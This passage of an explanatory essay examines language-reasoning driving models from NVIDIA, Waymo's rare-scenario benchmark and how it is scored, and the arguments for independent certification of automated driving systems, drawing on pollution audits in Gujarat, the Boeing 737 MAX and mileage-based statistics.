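To measure how much the words help, NVIDIA compared three versions of the model on a set of difficult scenes. Each version produced six possible paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the path the human driver took. The average error was 0.99 metres for a version that produced only paths. It fell to 0.93 metres when the model named its manoeuvre first, and to 0.87 metres when it also gave reasons. NVIDIA reports this as a 12 per cent improvement, and about half of it came from naming the manoeuvre. In ordinary scenes the total improvement was less than 5 per cent. Scoring only the closest of six paths makes all three versions look more accurate than they would be in a real car, which has to choose one path without knowing which is best.

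NVIDIA also tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA left out encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same with reasoning (0.87 kilometres) as without it (0.86 kilometres). Other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

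The model takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path on a powerful workstation processor, just fast enough to replan ten times a second. Writing the explanation takes 70 of those milliseconds. The model is far faster than GPT-4o, which needed several seconds in SanDRA. It also reacts faster than a person, but a fair comparison would add the time the car needs to detect a change over several images and apply the brakes.

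The processor in a car is usually slower. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller onboard model. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives its delay as 160 to 190 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 2.1 to 2.5 metres. The model saves computing by reasoning only when a scene requires it, so it has to recognise which scenes do, just as a car has to recognise when to ask for remote assistance.

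A larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out on August 4, 2026. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* reports that carmakers and other developers may modify it and use it commercially.

### A test made of rare situations

Xu and colleagues at Waymo turned the rare scenes they had filtered from the company's driving logs into a public test called WOD-E2E. They sorted 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, into 11 categories such as construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. *End-to-End Driving* shows a flock of birds, a fallen scooter and a car driving against traffic at 70 miles per hour. For the Spotlight category, the researchers used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects and then picked challenging scenes by hand. They reserved 1,505 clips for the final test, including every clip from certain cities, so a system can't succeed just by learning familiar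 streets.

A system receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It returns a path for the next five seconds. Several paths may be good, so the system doesn't have to copy the original driver. Trained raters chose three possible paths for each scene, at least one of them acceptable. They started each path at ten points and subtracted two for a safety, legality or reaction-time problem, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

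A system receives a path's rating if its own path stays close to that one. For a path that starts at 25 miles per hour or more, the limits after five seconds are 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. Beyond them, the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the limit. Suppose a system's path matches one rated 10 at three seconds but is 2.7 metres to the side of it at five seconds. That is 1.5 times the limit, so the five-second score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, and the average of the two scores is 6.6.

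No scene can score below 4, however bad the path. A system that heads straight for a parked truck could get the same 4 as one that takes a harmless wrong turn. An average score can therefore hide the rare disasters that matter most for safety.

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the highest published score, from a method that adjusts how strongly Alpamayo 1.5's explanations influence its path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) came very close with a small network that uses no language model or world model. *DriveMA* (2026) describes a model that names its manoeuvre in words. The leader in 2025 was a language-trained model described in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025).

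| System | Approach | Score (4 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | Explains its decision, then produces a path | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | Compares 64 paths using images | 8.110 |
| DriveMA | Names the manoeuvre, then produces a path | 8.079 |
| Poutine | Learns from written explanations | 7.99 |
| SimWAM | Builds on a video generator | 7.84 |

The top systems' scores are too close for their ranking to mean much. If scores vary by about two points from scene to scene, the average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the first two systems. Scores are also considerably lower on the hardest scenes. A smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on Spotlight.

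Rowe and colleagues provide a human reference by scoring the original recorded driving, which got 8.13. But the recordings mix human and automated driving, so this isn't purely a human score. It also comes from 479 scenes that are separate from the final test. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on those scenes and 7.91 in the final test. If the final scenes are harder, the recorded drivers would probably have scored lower on them too, and the best systems may already be ahead. If Poutine did worse because the cities were unfamiliar to it, the recorded drivers might still have scored 8.13.

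### Whether the words help

GGDriver's result suggests that a planner can handle rare situations without reasoning in words. GGDriver first proposes 64 paths, then examines at full resolution the parts of the camera images that each path would cross. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead takes up very little of an image, and many planners lose such details when they compress the scene. This full-resolution step raised the score by 0.33 over a similar planner without it.

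KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes another small model that drives from camera images. The research group trained it in less than a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, and reports that it outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. One explanation is that reasoning in words adds little to driving. Another is that these tests mostly reward perception and steering, and contain few scenes that require reasoning.

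Written reasoning may be more useful during training than on the road. When Rowe and colleagues left written explanations out of Poutine's training, its score on the 479 scenes fell from 8.12 to 7.94. But when the trained model wrote out its reasoning before each path, it scored 8.08, slightly worse than when it produced the path directly. If this holds more widely, a car could get much of the benefit of language without the delay of writing out its reasoning as it drives.

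Rowe and colleagues also found good evidence that such a model can cope with new surroundings. A version that learned to drive only from recordings made in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left, scored 7.74 on Waymo's American scenes, while the same underlying language model with no driving training scored 5.59. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that learned systems work only near their training data, although most of what the model had to recognise, such as cars and pedestrians, exists in both countries.

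Seo and Joa tested the effect of reasoning more directly by removing the explanation and leaving everything else the same. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 243 of 300 simulated scenes without its explanations and 252 with them, a difference that could be chance. It passed 262 when a small controller adjusted the explanation's influence at each step. At-fault collisions fell from 21 without explanations to 13 with them, and to 7 with the controller.

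These results show that a model's explanation affects the car's path, so invented facts in it are dangerous. In one simulated scene, Alpamayo's explanation called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the car followed it. Seo and Joa cite a 2026 paper by Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, which found that fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example relevant to Waymo's trouble with work zones. Before reinforcement learning, the model overlooked construction barriers and described ordinary traffic. Afterwards, it mentioned the construction and steered around it.

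NVIDIA has responded by grading the explanations with a separate model, AlpaJudge, whose scores it calibrated against human judgements. Developers can use AlpaJudge to pick training examples and reward better reasoning. But a high score for accuracy does not show that the explanation caused the action. Changing one input and checking how the output changes gives better evidence. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions by giving them the same scene twice with opposite instructions, such as to stop or to go, and comparing the paths. Researchers could test explanations in a similar way by editing a pedestrian out of the images and checking whether both the explanation and the path change.

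### From test scores to traffic

WOD-E2E scores a single five-second plan that no car carries out. On a real road, a small error moves the car, which changes the next image and may lead to a larger error. KE:SAI describes a common failure that such tests can miss. In most recordings, a car's speed a few seconds later is close to its present speed, so a network can do well in training by predicting that the car will hold its speed. The car then brakes too late when the one ahead slows down. KE:SAI addresses this by training the network to interpret images before letting it use the car's speed.

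Waymo's researchers tested whether their score reflects what happens in traffic by driving a simulated car along paths that people had rated, while other road users reacted. Xu and colleagues report that the highest-rated path was also the best by the simulator's measures 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the path closest to the recorded one. With three rated paths per scene, guessing would be right about a third of the time. The score is therefore useful for choosing among a few short plans, but it provides less evidence about a police stop or a power cut, which can last much longer than five seconds.

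GGDriver scored 8.77 in construction scenes, well above its 7.85 for cyclists, although work zones are among the situations where Waymo's cars have had the most trouble. The systems differ, but so do the tasks, since steering around cones for five seconds is easier than recognizing that the whole lane ahead is closed.

NVIDIA now trains its models partly in simulations where the car's actions affect what happens next. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, this improved driving performance by 48.9 per cent over the best version without such training. The improvement was again measured in simulation, so its value on the road depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

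There is little public evidence from real roads for models that reason in words. NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle, which drove through city traffic without anyone intervening. The account of the test describes a stop at a red light followed by a turn, and gives no mileage. The test shows that the model can run a car in real time, but it cannot show how often the car would crash, because even by Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers have an injury crash only about once in 150,000 miles.

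Waymo's cars have driven many miles, but they combine learned models with maps, written rules and remote assistance, so it is not possible to tell from their crash record what any one part contributes. Comparing the cars before and after a change to a single model would be more informative. Waymo could report, for example, the share of closed lanes the cars entered and the share of dark traffic lights at which they asked for help.

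## The case for and against third-party certification

Waymo decides whether to publish such figures, and outsiders would have to trust its count. Some engineers and safety campaigners therefore want someone other than the maker or operator to examine an automated driving system before it carries the public. Abuelsamid (2023) notes in *Self-Certification of Transportation Safety Is Bound to Fail* that nobody gets a driving licence simply by declaring that they know how to drive.

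The argument for third-party certification has five premises. Outsiders can't judge a system's safety from what its maker publishes. Makers gain by launching early. Regulators who wait for crashes act too late, because all the cars in a fleet share the same faults. An outside examiner would catch some faults that the maker missed. Finally, the examiner would stay independent of the maker.

None of these premises depends on what learned systems can do. Even if the sceptics are wrong and software can handle a new situation as well as any person, one company's system may still contain a bug, or its remote assistance centre may have too few staff, and passengers can't tell. If the sceptics are right, a certifier will find more faults and should approve narrower operating domains, but the reasons for having a certifier are the same. Waymo's cars drove past school buses because two rules conflicted,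 which can happen in any kind of software.

### What outsiders can see

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 61 per cent said they would be afraid to ride in one. It attributes this fear partly to a lack of accessible, comparable and independent safety data.

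A passenger who reads Waymo's crash data and the IIHS study has better evidence about its cars than about any taxi driver, which weakens the case for certification. But no other company publishes enough for such a comparison, and crash totals describe software that the company may since have replaced. Crash totals also omit most illegal passes of school buses, because few cause a crash. Koopman objects that the totals can fall while the risk to one group rises.

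A new company has no driving record to publish. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the engineer Steven Shladover writes that American drivers have an injury crash about once every 61,000 hours and a fatal one about once every 3.6 million hours. A start-up with 100 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would take two months to drive 61,000 hours and nearly ten years to drive 3.6 million. Anyone who wants to judge its safety sooner needs evidence from inside the company.

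Legislators could instead require companies to publish more. This would be cheaper than certification and would work well for mileage and crash counts. It would work less well for source code or video of identifiable people in the street, which a company may have good reason to keep private but an examiner could study in confidence. Shladover wants companies to report near misses as well as crashes, and to disclose enough data for independent experts to vet. He also wants each company to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, for regulators to approve before deployment.

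### Reasons to launch early

A company that launches before its rivals wins customers, collects data and impresses investors. Shladover thinks Cruise put fast expansion ahead of safety, and says it had no chief safety officer or effective system for managing safety.

Cruise's fate is also evidence against the need for certification, because one terrible crash and the company's failure to disclose all of it ended the business. Opponents can argue that lawsuits, insurance premiums and recalls already give companies enough reason to be careful. A robotaxi operator may have more reason than an ordinary carmaker, since it runs the cars itself and can't blame a customer's driving.

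Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about federal car safety standards, strongly stresses the role of the courts. In *An Open Letter to Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi*, Nader (2026) recalls that carmakers once warned that regulation and liability would stifle innovation. Consumer Watchdog quotes his statement that "Accountability produces safety. Immunity produces casualties," along with his example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018.

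*Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026) describes the two measures Nader was attacking. One was a California ballot initiative, backed by Uber, that proposed to cap lawyers' contingency fees in car accident cases at 25 per cent, which Uber said would leave more money for victims. The other was an amendment in Congress that would limit the liability of companies like Uber when drivers on their apps crash. Both concern access to the courts, so Nader's letter is better evidence of support for liability than for certification.

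Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a start-up worth $200 million can earn an extra $10 million by launching six months early, with a 2 per cent chance that an undiscovered fault will do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so society would be better off if the company waited. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $4 million, and it can expect to profit by launching early.

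Compulsory insurance would correct this if the insurer could tell a careful start-up from a careless one. The insurer would have to examine the system or pay someone else to do it, which is how classification societies became important in shipping. The argument is weaker for Waymo, because Alphabet could pay very large damages and has a reputation to protect.

### One fault in every car

A software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a human driver's bad habit. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its whole fleet prone to driving past stopped school buses, and the company finished the repair nearly two months after the first known case.

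The time a repair takes matters more as a fleet grows. Suppose a fault injures someone once every million miles and engineers notice the pattern after three injuries. A fleet that drives a million miles a month takes about three months to reach three injuries, while one that drives 10 million takes about nine days. If the repair then takes a month and the cars keep driving, the small fleet injures one more person and the large fleet injures ten more.

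Makers can reply that a fleet is also much easier to correct than millions of human drivers. A company can withdraw a release within hours, or take every car off the freeway, as Waymo did after its cars kept entering closed lanes. It can also try new software in a tenth of its cars first. Such trials are good at finding common faults, but they need a long time to find rare ones. In the example, a tenth of the large fleet drives a million miles a month, so a two-week trial of the faulty software would have a 63 per cent chance of ending without an injury. The company would probably then install the software in all its cars.

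This is a reason to look for faults before release, but the maker could do that itself. Outside certification is worth the trouble only if the examiner finds faults that the maker would not.

### What an examiner could find

Henry Liu, who wrote about the curse of rarity with Shuo Feng, proposes a driving test for automated cars. He directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre. Liu told Fortune (2024) that a basic test should be "small cake" for a company confident enough to deploy its system widely, and asked why it would hinder deployment. He noted that Europe and China already use third-party tests. Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire also argue for a test in The Hill, where they contrast Waymo's safety record with the public's distrust.

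But a test that easy will catch only plainly incompetent systems. Waymo's cars would very probably have passed a basic test in the same month they drove into closed lanes. A short test works for people partly because someone who can drive well on twenty streets can usually drive well on the rest, and it is unclear how far this is true of a given automated driving system. Cummings's observations suggest that the result might also depend on the time of day.

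Nobody has agreed on a test hard enough to show whether self-driving cars can handle unusual situations. An outside examiner would also have fewer engineers and far less data than Waymo, so it may seem unlikely to find problems that Waymo missed.

But an examiner can be much worse than the maker at finding faults and still be useful. Suppose the maker's tests miss 10 per cent of serious faults. If the examiner finds half of those, only 5 per cent reach the road, which halves the danger. This works only if the examiner tests differently from the maker. An examiner that reruns the maker's scenarios on the maker's simulator will mostly miss the same faults. One that chose its own scenarios could have tried every situation in which a car should stay stopped, and might have noticed the school bus fault before the public did.

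Some companies already hire outside auditors. EVMagz reports that the German certification company TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case programme and remote assistance, and found that they followed an industry guideline and an international standard. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD also assessed Mobileye's safety management favourably, according to AutoTechInsight's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* (2026).

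These audits examined how the companies work. They can reveal a missing procedure or poor training, but they can't rule out individual mistakes, such as the wrong answer a Waymo assistant gave about a school bus in Austin. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor in South Carolina, argued in a statement on the Stanford CIS website (2026) that the best proxy for the cars' safety is the trustworthiness of the companies. If he is right, audits of this kind make more sense. An examiner could judge a company's trustworthiness partly by comparing its reports of past incidents with its recordings.

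### The cost of delay

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each month that certification delays them will mean more injuries. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, made a similar point in 2016, asking how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars.

In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They calculated road deaths under hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how widely people used the cars and how well the cars performed. They found that allowing the cars earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and that in the long term waiting did not save lives in any of the futures.

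Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were 10 per cent safer when they went on sale. Their result is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but somebody still has to find out whether a system meets the lower standard. Crash records can't show this quickly, because fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to demonstrate a 10 per cent improvement on the human rate in the IIHS study. An examination might delay the cars by weeks or months, whereas waiting for them to go from 10 to 90 per cent safer might take many years.

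Holding back a fleet for those weeks could lead to more serious crashes. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected at the human rate, or about two fewer for every 10 million miles. If an examination holds back a fleet that would drive 10 million miles a month, and people drive those miles instead, a month's delay would lead to about two more serious crashes at that rate.

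But suppose there is a probability *p* that the new system has a fault that makes it three times as dangerous as human drivers, and that the company would need two months to find and fix it on the road. With the fault, the fleet would have about 8.6 more serious crashes than human drivers in that time. If the examiner is sure to find the fault, a month's delay is worthwhile when 8.6*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 19 per cent. If the examination takes a week, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. A slow certifier could therefore do more harm than good with a company that rarely makes such mistakes.

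Delaying an update usually does less harm than delaying a launch, because the cars keep running on their old software in the meantime. The exception is an update that repairs a dangerous fault. A sensible rule would let the company install it at once and have it examined afterwards.

*Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) gives another reason to welcome the cars. The average vehicle in the United States is more than 12 years old, and robotaxi fleets will probably stay much newer, so passengers would benefit from modern safety equipment even without the automation. But Smith also reminds enthusiasts that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that self-driving cars don't explain the difference. Governments can make roads safer in other ways while they examine the cars, although this would not bring back people who died because of an unnecessary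 delay.

Certification might also make designs harder to change. A company that updates its software every two weeks can't wait a month for each approval, so it would probably save up its changes, and its engineers might leave a known weakness in place rather than go through certification again. A standard based on today's cars might require lidar and exclude a later design that is safer without it. To avoid these problems, a certifier could set requirements for the car's performance, approve the company's procedure for testing updates, and fully examine only some of the updates.

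Small companies would find certification harder to afford. If an examination costs $5 million, it adds 5 cents a mile for a company that drives 100 million miles a year and $5 a mile for one that drives a million. Setting fees in proportion to mileage would remove most of this disadvantage. A certificate may also be worth more to a start-up, which has no record comparable to Waymo's 300 million miles of driving to show a city or an insurer.

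Miller (2026), in *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All*, describes the dispute over federal rules with an economist's phrase, "bootleggers and Baptists". In the original example, Baptists supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers. Established robotaxi companies could likewise support a demanding test because it would keep out competitors.

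The industry wants federal rules of some kind. In February 2026, the chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked a Senate committee to create a comprehensive national framework (Farrah, 2026). The more important disagreement is over what the framework should contain, since it could require outside certification or let companies certify themselves. If the companies also write the test, they can shape it around their own cars.

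### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A certifier that depends on its clients for work has a reason to please them. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, a court had required many factories there to file a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited auditors to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator strike off anyone who cheated. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

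The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one, the old system continued. In the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

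| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

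In response, the factories cut their pollution by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were at most risk of severe penalties because the regulator saved these for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015 and uses software to select them so that officials can't influence the choice.

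Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not vary them at random. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

Gujarat had dozens of firms auditing factory pollution, but a country may have only three or four bodies able to examine an automated driving system, so examiners and companies would soon know each other well. Safety is also harder to measure than pollution. A second team can repeat a test drive or a simulation, but whether a system is acceptably safe is partly a matter of judgement, which gives a friendly examiner more room to be generous.

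### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has long had the kind of certification that advocates want for cars, but the Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, which had new flight control software called MCAS. MCAS relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS used no machine learning, so the case isn't evidence about the limits of learned systems.

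*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the checks failed. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to this.

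In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, although federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another representative asked in 2015 whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design. In a Boeing survey the next year, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

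The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A certifier can complete every required step and still approve a dangerous design if it learns about the design mainly from the manufacturer.

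Handing certification to a government department would not by itself make the examiner independent, because public agencies can come under the same pressure. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on several safety questions. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was re-examining the 737 MAX after the crashes.

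Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. According to the Reuters story *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*, the FAA said in 2022 that Boeing's delegated employees must be able to "act without interference by company officials". In 2019, the agency stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.

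In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began alternating weeks in issuing some of these certificates. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and it returned the job to Boeing in July. This arrangement resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that Boeing knew which weeks were its own. It also checked how well Boeing built each aircraft, whereas the problem with MCAS was in the design.

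The inspector general says that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. The 737 MAX is therefore weaker evidence against certification than against letting a manufacturer's employees judge its designs and decide which of their doubts to report to the regulator.

### Who should choose, pay and check the certifier

A public authority should choose the certifier for each company, at random if there are enough qualified bodies. Gujarat's old three-year limit did little good because the factories also chose the next auditor. If a country has only a few qualified bodies, the authority could rotate them on a fixed schedule and stop them from doing other paid work for the companies they examine. Waymo's audits by TÜV SÜD would not meet this standard if Waymo chose the auditor, as companies usually do for voluntary audits.

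The companies can still pay for certification, as long as they don't pay the certifier directly. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) described a scheme in which developers would pay fees to a licensing authority, which would use the money to fund a panel of outside experts. Fees based on mileage would suit small companies. The payment for each examination should be the same whether the system passes or fails, and high enough to cover the work. Gujarat's audits were so cheap that auditors had little reason to measure anything.

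Somebody also has to check the certifier. A second team could repeat a random sample of its tests without warning, and the authority could compare its approvals with later recalls and crashes. But a certifier that loses work whenever an approved car crashes will protect itself by refusing good systems, and nobody will know which crashes those systems would have prevented. The authority could tie the certifier's pay to how closely its results match the repeat tests, as Gujarat did with auditors' readings, which avoids rewarding strictness for its own sake.

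The certifier's staff need direct access to the company's recordings, test failures and engineers, and should report serious doubts straight to the authority. At Boeing, employees raised some of the right questions but the answers stayed inside the company. The authority needs enough engineers of its own to understand such reports, and its managers should have to give written reasons when they overrule those engineers.

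A certificate should not protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. The manufacturer will nearly always know more about its system than the examiner, and if approval gave it immunity, it would have less reason to reveal a fault the examiner missed.

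## What evidence a certifier could demand

Nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of, so a certifier has to rely on indirect checks. It can limit how often a car fails overall, try the car in situations that its maker has not seen, and check that it slows down, stops or asks for help when it can't interpret a scene. Some faults will get past all these checks, so the certifier also needs a way to notice them while the fleet is still small.

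### Counting miles

The simplest evidence is distance driven without a death. Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, independently from one mile to the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−*rn*). A certifier who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *r* needs a distance so long that a fleet with rate *r* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death. For any confidence level *C*, the certifier sets e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solves for the distance:

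*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

When *C* is 0.95, the numerator is about 3. Safe Home Alabama's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* gives the American death rate in 2023 as 1.26 per 100 million miles, so *n* is about 238 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025, which raises *n* to 272 million miles.

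Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of what test drives could prove. From the 2013 death rate, they calculated that the cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. If they were 20 per cent safer than people, they would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving that they were safer at all. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was no higher than the reported human rate.

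Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before launch. Waymo has since driven more than 300 million miles, which exceeds the 238 million required if there are no deaths. But one death raises the requirement to about 376 million miles, and two raise it to about 500 million.

Waymo also drove those miles with many versions of its software. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that test evidence must come from the same version, and says that reusing data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible because nobody can explain what the components do. On this view, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every two weeks never has more than 10 million relevant miles. Even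 with no deaths, those miles would show only that the fleet's death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, or 24 times the human rate in 2023.

Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict when a company has changed very little. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that takes into account what an assessor already has good reason to believe. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case consistent with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident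 that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder because the assessor needs a reason to believe the new version is no worse than the old one. Waymo presumably believed this about its August 2025 release, which made cars drive past stopped school buses.

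Mileage is weak evidence about any particular kind of unusual situation. A fleet will meet a situation that occurs once per 100 million miles only two or three times in 238 million. But unlike a list of tests, mileage can provide an upper bound on the total harm from every kind of situation on those roads, including kinds that nobody has identified, because a death counts whatever caused it.

### Tests the maker has not seen

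The same formula works for test scenarios. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 per cent of scenarios, a certifier needs to run about 300 (3/0.01) without a failure. A car that fails in exactly 1 per cent of scenarios would have a 4.9 per cent chance of passing all 300.

The scenarios have to be secret, because a company that knew them could train its software to pass only those 300. They also have to be drawn independently from a larger pool. The certifier should replace scenarios after using them, since a company can record everything its car encounters during a test.

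A failure rate of 1 per cent may still be too high. If a fleet meets 1,000 closed lanes a week, it could drive into ten of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scenarios, which is practical only in simulation.

The result applies only to the pool of scenarios the certifier drew from. Testing a car in 300 lanes closed with cones provides no evidence about how it would handle a rolling police roadblock, which has no cones. Adding another 3,000 coned lanes wouldn't help, because the roadblock still couldn't be selected.

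A certifier can do better by sampling kinds of situation as well as variants of each kind. Road crews, police officers, school bus drivers and engineers from other cities could all contribute to a pool of situations. If the certifier picked 300 different kinds at random and the car handled them all, the car would probably fail on fewer than 1 per cent of the kinds in the pool. If the 300 scenarios were instead 30 variants each of ten kinds, a car that handled them all might still fail on as many as 26 per cent of the kinds in the pool, because the certifier would have sampled only ten.

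Such a pool still omits situations that no contributor has thought of, but it can include many that the maker has missed. Situations that other people know about and the maker has missed are a large part of the problem in practice. For example, police officers already knew about traffic breaks when a Waymo tried to get past one.

### The Michigan driving test

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan has developed a two-part test. Both parts treat the car as a black box, so the examiner needs no access to its software (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

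The first part resembles a human driving test and covers known situations, such as a car cutting in ahead. To design the cut-in test, the group extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. For each version of the test, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. A version counts as high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99 per cent of the human drivers used. The car attempts each selected version three times and fails if it collides even once.

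In the second part, the car drives laps of a simulated town among traffic modelled on human drivers. Crashes would be too rare if these drivers behaved normally, so the simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres much more frequent and gives each resulting crash less weight. For example, if simulated drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives the same average crash rate as ordinary driving but needs far fewer miles.

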